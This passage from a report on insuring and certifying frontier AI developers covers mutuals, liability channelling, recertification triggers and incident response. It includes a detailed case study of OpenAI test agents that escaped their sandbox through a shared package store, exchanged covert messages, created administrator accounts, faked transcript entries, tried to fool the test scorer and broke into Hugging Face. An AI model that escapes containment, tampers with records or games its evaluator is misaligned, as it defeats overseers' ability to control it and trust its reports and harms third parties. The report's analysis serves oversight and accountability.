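Suppose instead that all five members' models share a flaw, and that each year there is a 1 percent chance that criminals discover it and cause a $20 billion loss through each model. The mutual would then face a single $100 billion loss about once a century.

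If one member of a five-member mutual causes a $20 billion loss, the members can split it and pay $4 billion each. But if all five cause such a loss, each member's share of the $100 billion total is $20 billion, the same as it would have owed without the mutual. Sharing doesn't reduce what any member pays in this case, because each pays as much toward the others' losses as it receives from them for its own.

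After five years without an accident, the mutual in the earlier example has $5.5 billion from savings, reinsurance and catastrophe bonds. If each of the five members has $5 billion in assets and hands over all of it, the total rises by $25 billion to $30.5 billion. Victims would still have $69.5 billion in uncompensated losses, and all five developers would be bankrupt.

Adding members would do little to spread the risk if their models had the same flaw. The mutual would need more money from outside the industry, and its policies should state the most it will pay for losses from one cause. It would also have to define "one cause" carefully, because five attacks that use the same trick over three months could count as one event or five.

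A mutual is better placed to prevent losses that hit many members at once than to pay for them. It could keep a register of what its members share, such as cloud providers, data suppliers, software tools and test contractors. When one member found a trick that got past its filters, the mutual could require the others to test for it the same day. It could also charge members more for depending on the same supplier, though the extra charge shouldn't push a developer into replacing a good supplier with a worse one.

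### Dividing the bill

Suppose a flaw in a model lets criminals take money through agents at 1,000 banks, and customers of each bank lose $30 million, or $30 billion in total. The developer has $20 billion in assets and the application builder has $100 million. The banks could have limited the damage by requiring an employee to approve large payments. The law and the companies' contracts could divide the cost in several ways:

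| Arrangement | Who has a reason to take care | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|
| The builder indemnifies the banks | Mainly the builder, up to its $100 million | The builder pays about $100,000 per bank, and the banks pay the rest |
| The developer indemnifies the banks | Mainly the developer, up to its $20 billion | The developer pays two-thirds, and the banks pay the rest |
| All the companies share liability | Every company, but less if its share is small or fixed | The developer and the banks; the builder soon runs out of money |
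| The law channels liability to the banks | The banks, which can't see inside the model | Most banks could probably find $30 million |
| The law channels liability to the developer | The developer, which doesn't set payment limits | The developer and its insurer, up to what they have |

An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another company's losses. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities. Even an uncapped indemnity is limited by what the developer can pay, and a developer that indemnifies thousands of customers may face all their claims in the same week. Indemnities also depend on bargaining power. A large developer can refuse to indemnify a small firm that builds on its model, and that firm may then leave its own customer, such as a bank, to bear a risk the customer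 can't inspect. People outside the contract can still sue, but they can't rely on the indemnity.

Shared liability gives every company some reason to take care, but a company that bears only part of a loss has less reason to prevent it. Suppose each bank has a 1 percent chance a year of a $30 million loss, and an approval rule that costs $50,000 a year would halve that chance. The rule would prevent $150,000 of expected losses a year. A bank liable for the full loss would adopt it, but a bank with a fixed 20 percent share would save only $30,000 and wouldn't.

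Courts can assign careless companies larger shares of the liability, but they need evidence of who was careless. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* predicts that developers, data providers, system integrators and users will dispute who caused a loss. Losses with unclear responsibility are among the hardest to insure, according to a study by the insurance economist Martin Eling described in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Some laws let victims collect the whole amount from any company that shares the blame. This protects victims when the builder goes bankrupt, but it makes the richest company pay for the builder's mistakes.

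Nuclear law avoids most of these disputes by channelling liability to the plant operator. Under the main international treaties, the operator is liable for an accident even if a supplier's faulty part caused it, and must carry insurance. Victims know whom to sue, and suppliers don't each have to insure against the same accident. The result is similar in the United States, where victims can sue a supplier but the operator's insurance pays.

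The drawback is that suppliers have less to lose from selling a faulty part. Operators can make up for this by inspecting parts and choosing suppliers carefully. A 2010 Indian law let operators recover money from suppliers of defective equipment. Foreign reactor makers were then reluctant to sell to India, so making suppliers liable can leave buyers with fewer suppliers to choose from.

The AI industry has no exact equivalent of a nuclear operator. The banks control the agents and, in this example, have the money to pay, but they can't repair the model. The developer can repair it but can't pay the full $30 billion or set each bank's payment limits. For ordinary losses, the deployer should probably compensate its customers first and then recover money from any supplier that broke a contract, for instance by changing the model without notice. Most deployers can afford ordinary losses, and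 they will keep sensible payment limits if they have to pay when those limits fail.

The case for channelling liability to the frontier developer is stronger for catastrophes that harm outsiders, such as an attack on a power network. There are few developers, so a government can require all of them to carry insurance and a mutual can inspect them. The developer should still be able to recover a limited amount from a builder that removed a certified safeguard or ignored a warning. Without that right, builders and deployers would have little financial reason to maintain the safeguards.

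The same rule would suit accidents during testing. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into could claim from Anthropic without first establishing which company had misunderstood the other. Anthropic could then recover part of the money from its contractor, Irregular, if Irregular had skipped a check that its certificate required.

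## Keeping certificates and cover valid, and responding to a failure

If a contractor seals its test environment in January and reopens a connection in March, its certificate is no longer accurate. An insurance policy can also go out of date when a developer changes the safeguards the insurer used to set the premium. Certifiers and insurers need rules for when to reassess and what to do when a safety claim turns out to be false.

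### What should trigger a fresh check

| Trigger | Example | What to check | The old certificate in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer replaces version 3.2 with 3.3 | The tests behind the original claim | Covers only version 3.2 |
| New tools or permissions | An agent that could read invoices can now pay them | What the agent does with its new powers | Covers only the agent without them |
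| Weaker safeguards | The developer loosens a filter that blocked too many honest customers | How easily testers get past the filter | The certifier suspends it |
| Serious incident | A model gets out of its test environment | Whether the claim was ever true, and whether related systems have the same fault | The certifier suspends the claim in doubt |
| Set date | Six months have passed | Everything, including whether the tests have become too easy | Expires |

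A certificate needs a set expiry date because a claim can become false even if the developer changes nothing. For example, someone may publish a new way to get past filters. A certifier that hears of one should test it without waiting for the certificate to expire.

Developers make too many small changes for a full audit after each one. Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to require a new certificate. One workable rule is to run a short automated test after every change and call in the auditor if the result moves by more than a fixed amount.

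The developer should compare each update with the certified version, not with the previous update. Suppose attacks on the certified model succeed 0.5 percent of the time, the certificate allows up to 1 percent, and a rise of 0.2 percentage points triggers a check. Ten updates that each add 0.1 points would take the rate to 1.5 percent, and none would trigger a check if the developer compared each one only with the one before.

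Rules for suspending a certificate can also be too sensitive. If every repair triggered a suspension, a developer might put off urgent repairs. The developer should be free to tighten a safeguard immediately and let the certifier check the change afterwards.

### Continuous monitoring and periodic audits

If a developer switches off a filter at a random moment, an auditor who visits once a year will find out after six months on average, and one who visits every quarter will find out after about six weeks. An automatic check that runs every hour would detect the change within an hour. The developer also couldn't evade this check by switching the filter back on the day before.

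Monitoring needs a permanent connection to the developer's systems, which is more intrusive than a visit and gives attackers another possible way in. The developer can reduce both problems by sending only a few signals, such as a digital fingerprint of the model, whether the filter is running and how many requests it has blocked. For companies that use AI agents, Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get similar data from model developers and cloud providers, which already hold much of it. A frontier developer, however, would be reporting on itself, so its certifier would have to check that the signals were genuine.

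Automated monitoring is expensive to set up, but each further check costs almost nothing, while every visit takes experts' time. Monitoring therefore suits things that change often and that software can measure. Brundage and colleagues would use it for models' behaviour and settings, review releases and incidents as they happen, and examine management and safety culture once or twice a year. Trout and colleagues want the yearly audit to have two rounds, with time in between for the company to fix the problems the auditors found. A company that didn't fix them would pay a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal.

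Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the alarms. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alarm two weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the staff on call let the test continue. Software can't easily measure how staff will respond to an alarm, but an auditor can ask them or run a drill.

### When a statement in an application proves false

An insurer can't inspect everything, so it relies partly on what the applicant discloses. Under English law, a business must disclose every important fact that its senior managers know or that a reasonable search would reveal. If it deliberately or recklessly misleads the insurer, the insurer can cancel the policy from the start, refuse all claims and keep the premiums.

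If a developer makes an honest mistake, the insurer's remedy depends on what it would have done had it known the truth. Suppose a developer pays a premium of $100 million because it wrongly believes that a safeguard works, and the insurer would otherwise have charged $200 million. The insurer then owes only half of each claim. In many American states, an insurer can cancel the policy over an important false statement even if the applicant believed it.

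Insurers have used this power. In 2022, Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it required a second proof of identity for remote access, but Travelers found that the manufacturer used this check only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

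The threat of losing cover encourages companies to be honest when they apply, but it can also discourage them from reporting what they learn later. Suppose a developer states in January that its agents can't reach the internet during tests, and in May an engineer sees one online. Reporting this would reveal that the January statement was false, and the developer could lose its cover.

Suppose reporting would cost the developer $50 million in surcharges and legal trouble. If it keeps quiet, the insurer has a 20 percent chance of finding out and imposing a $100 million penalty, so silence costs $20 million on average. The insurer could make reporting cheaper than silence by raising the penalty above $250 million or by cutting the cost of reporting below $20 million. If the penalty is loss of cover, raising it is dangerous because the people harmed in the next accident may receive nothing.

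### Paying victims first

An insurer can reduce the penalty for reporting by giving developers time to correct their statements. A developer that reported an honest mistake within, say, three days of discovering it would keep its cover and pay the premium it should have paid from the start. The insurer could also waive the surcharge for near misses, in which nobody was harmed, if the developer reported them promptly.

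NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoid a penalty. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar voluntary system for AI incidents. With so few frontier developers, rivals could often guess who had written a report, so a promise not to punish prompt reports would matter more than hiding the reporter's name.

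To protect victims, the insurer can pay them first and recover the money from the policyholder afterwards. Under British law on compulsory car insurance, the insurer must pay an injured pedestrian even if the driver lied on the application, and can then try to get the money back from the driver.

A mutual would often fail to recover everything it paid out because of a developer that had lied. In the earlier example, a developer has $5 billion in assets and pays a $2 billion deductible, and after five years the mutual's policy limit is $9.5 billion. If the mutual paid out the full limit, it could recover at most the developer's remaining $3 billion, and the honest members and their financial backers would lose the other $6.5 billion. That is unfair to them, but unlike the victims, they could have inspected the liar through the mutual. The mutual should also get its reinsurers to promise not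 to refuse to pay because one member deceived everyone.

The threat of having to repay money does little to deter a developer facing bankruptcy from lying. The mutual could therefore require a named executive to sign each important statement and accept personal liability for deliberate lies.

### The order of a response

After a failure, the developer, certifier and insurer should take these steps, although the early ones overlap:

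1. Notify anyone the failure may have harmed, the certifier and the insurer within a day of suspecting it.
2. Contain the damage by stopping the system and any related ones.
3. Preserve the records before anyone rebuilds the machines, and give a copy to someone outside the company.
4. Appoint an investigator whom the developer didn't choose, with the authority to follow the evidence.
5. Suspend the certificate, or narrow it to the parts that the failure doesn't call into question. If the danger continues, do this on the first day.
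6. Pay the victims, and argue afterwards about which company owes what.
7. Surcharge the member if it was careless, and keep the surcharge until it has repaired the fault.
8. Revise the standard so that every developer has to deal with the same weakness.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with their usual cyber safeguards switched off. The agents worked in separate environments that were supposed to have no internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a shared internal store. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence of events:

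| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving one another messages in the store | Nothing recorded |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in the store | An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access at about this time |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alarm; the staff on call advised that the test could continue |
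| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store, having earlier gained administrator control of it | Responders took it offline, blocked the known routes and told its manufacturer |
| 7–9 July | Found a new way to exchange messages and a new flaw that led to the internet | Testing resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Staff didn't yet know |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alarm led staff to connect the agents with the attack |

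Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signals or failed to act on them. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some of those signals could have led it to respond earlier.

OpenAI notified Hugging Face too late to help it stop the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably involved, and it announced this publicly a day later. Hugging Face had by then closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen passwords and keys, and informed law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

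Containment took more than a week. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, they had shut down the models they knew were related to the main model, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July, the responders found and shut down one more version.

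OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company now also expects staff to pause a test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. This rule may be the more important change, since staff had already received an alarm in June.

An insurer could help a smaller developer with containment. Trout and colleagues describe the 24-hour hotlines through which cyber insurers send clients lawyers and forensic specialists. A developer would also need engineers who can diagnose and stop a misbehaving agent, but few outside firms offer this service yet.

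### Records and the outside investigation

The agents had tried to tamper with the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found faked entries in about 7 percent of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. The fakes it found were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents had also gained control of the system holding their messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that the agents made important changes to the messages, but they can't rule it out. Developers should therefore keep logs on a separate system that agents can't reach.

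Preserving evidence can conflict with containment. OpenAI encrypted the main model and locked it away, which was sensible, but the investigators couldn't run experiments on it. In future, a company could keep one copy for investigators on an isolated computer.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks have this flaw.

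OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May warnings, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The terms excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into the systems, and whether OpenAI's response and planned repairs were adequate. A certifier would need answers to the excluded questions to decide whether to reinstate a certificate.

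The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They admit that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A mutual that required all its members to accept investigators would remove most of that pressure.

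A fuller investigation would examine why the models behaved this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned repairs address the cause, which could take weeks or months. An obvious lead is that OpenAI trained the main model while its agents had access to the unauthorised message board and the internet.

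A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, which lets it investigate air accidents without an airline's invitation. The board's conclusions about an accident's cause can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but the facts it collects can. The same rule for AI would make developers less afraid of a frank investigation without preventing victims from proving their case.

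### If OpenAI had held a certificate and belonged to a mutual

Suppose that on 1 May a certifier had confirmed that agents in OpenAI's cyber tests couldn't reach the internet. The claim would have been false by 26 May, and the certifier should have suspended the certificate as soon as the internal team saw an agent online, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Suspension would have helped only if OpenAI had stopped the tests until it passed a new check. A certifier that only confirmed the repairs of 5 and 6 July would have missed the new flaw, which nobody knew about. The certifier would have had a better chance of finding that flaw if it had let the same models try to escape for several days under close supervision.

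A certificate for the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol could have stayed in force for a while. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack used that model, but without the safeguards that customers get. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software of its public coding product cut the model's attacks on forbidden systems to less than 1 percent of their previous rate. The certifier should have repeated that experiment before relying on the result.

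Hugging Face could have claimed for its investigation, repairs and lost business. If these had come to $30 million, OpenAI would have paid the whole amount, because the mutual in the earlier example has a $2 billion deductible. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured incident report before they settle a major claim, but here the mutual would have had no claim to settle. Its membership contract should therefore require a report on any serious incident, whatever the loss.

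With a $20 billion loss, the other four members could each have faced calls of up to $1 billion, and they would have had good reason to dispute the claim. Liability policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and the agents broke in deliberately, although no employee wanted them to. The policy should therefore treat an agent's unauthorised act as an accident unless a manager ordered or knowingly allowed it.

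The members might also have objected that OpenAI knew about the danger. Suppose OpenAI had renewed its policy on 1 July and stated that no agent had escaped. It reports that the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board on 6 July, but an internal team had seen it in May. Under the English rule, the dispute would depend on whether a reasonable search would have included that team. It probably would have, because the statement concerned exactly what the team had seen. The mutual should still pay the victims first and then pursue OpenAI.

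Any surcharge should depend on the warnings that OpenAI didn't act on, not on the damage to Hugging Face, which was partly a matter of luck. OpenAI's decisions to publish a detailed account and admit outside investigators shouldn't count against it, because then the next member to have a failure would publish less.

The other members would have learned that agents can communicate through a shared service even when each works in its own environment, and that impossible tasks can lead agents to look for ways to cheat. The mutual could have required every member to check for both within days. Trout and colleagues warn that lessons from claims can take a year or more to reach the people who write standards and set premiums, so the mutual should send interim warnings before the investigation ends. OpenAI's voluntary disclosure partly served this purpose by prompting Anthropic to review its own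 test runs.

### What to ask about a certificate or policy

- Scope: Which exact claim did the certifier test, or which losses does the policy cover?
- Version: Does it name the model, safeguards, tools and permissions in use today?
- Date: When did the tests take place, when does the certificate or policy expire, and what changes would end it sooner?
- Access: What could the auditor examine, and what did the developer refuse to show?
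- Payer: Who chose and paid the certifier, and who can replace it? If there is a policy, does the insurer pay victims directly?
- Limit: What is the most the insurer will pay for one accident and in one year, and how much must the developer pay first?
- Exclusions: Does the policy cover catastrophes, unauthorised acts by agents and accidents during testing? Can the insurer refuse victims because the developer made a false statement?
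- Record of withdrawals: Has any certifier refused, suspended or withdrawn a certificate, or has any insurer cancelled cover? Ask the certifier or insurer as well as the developer.
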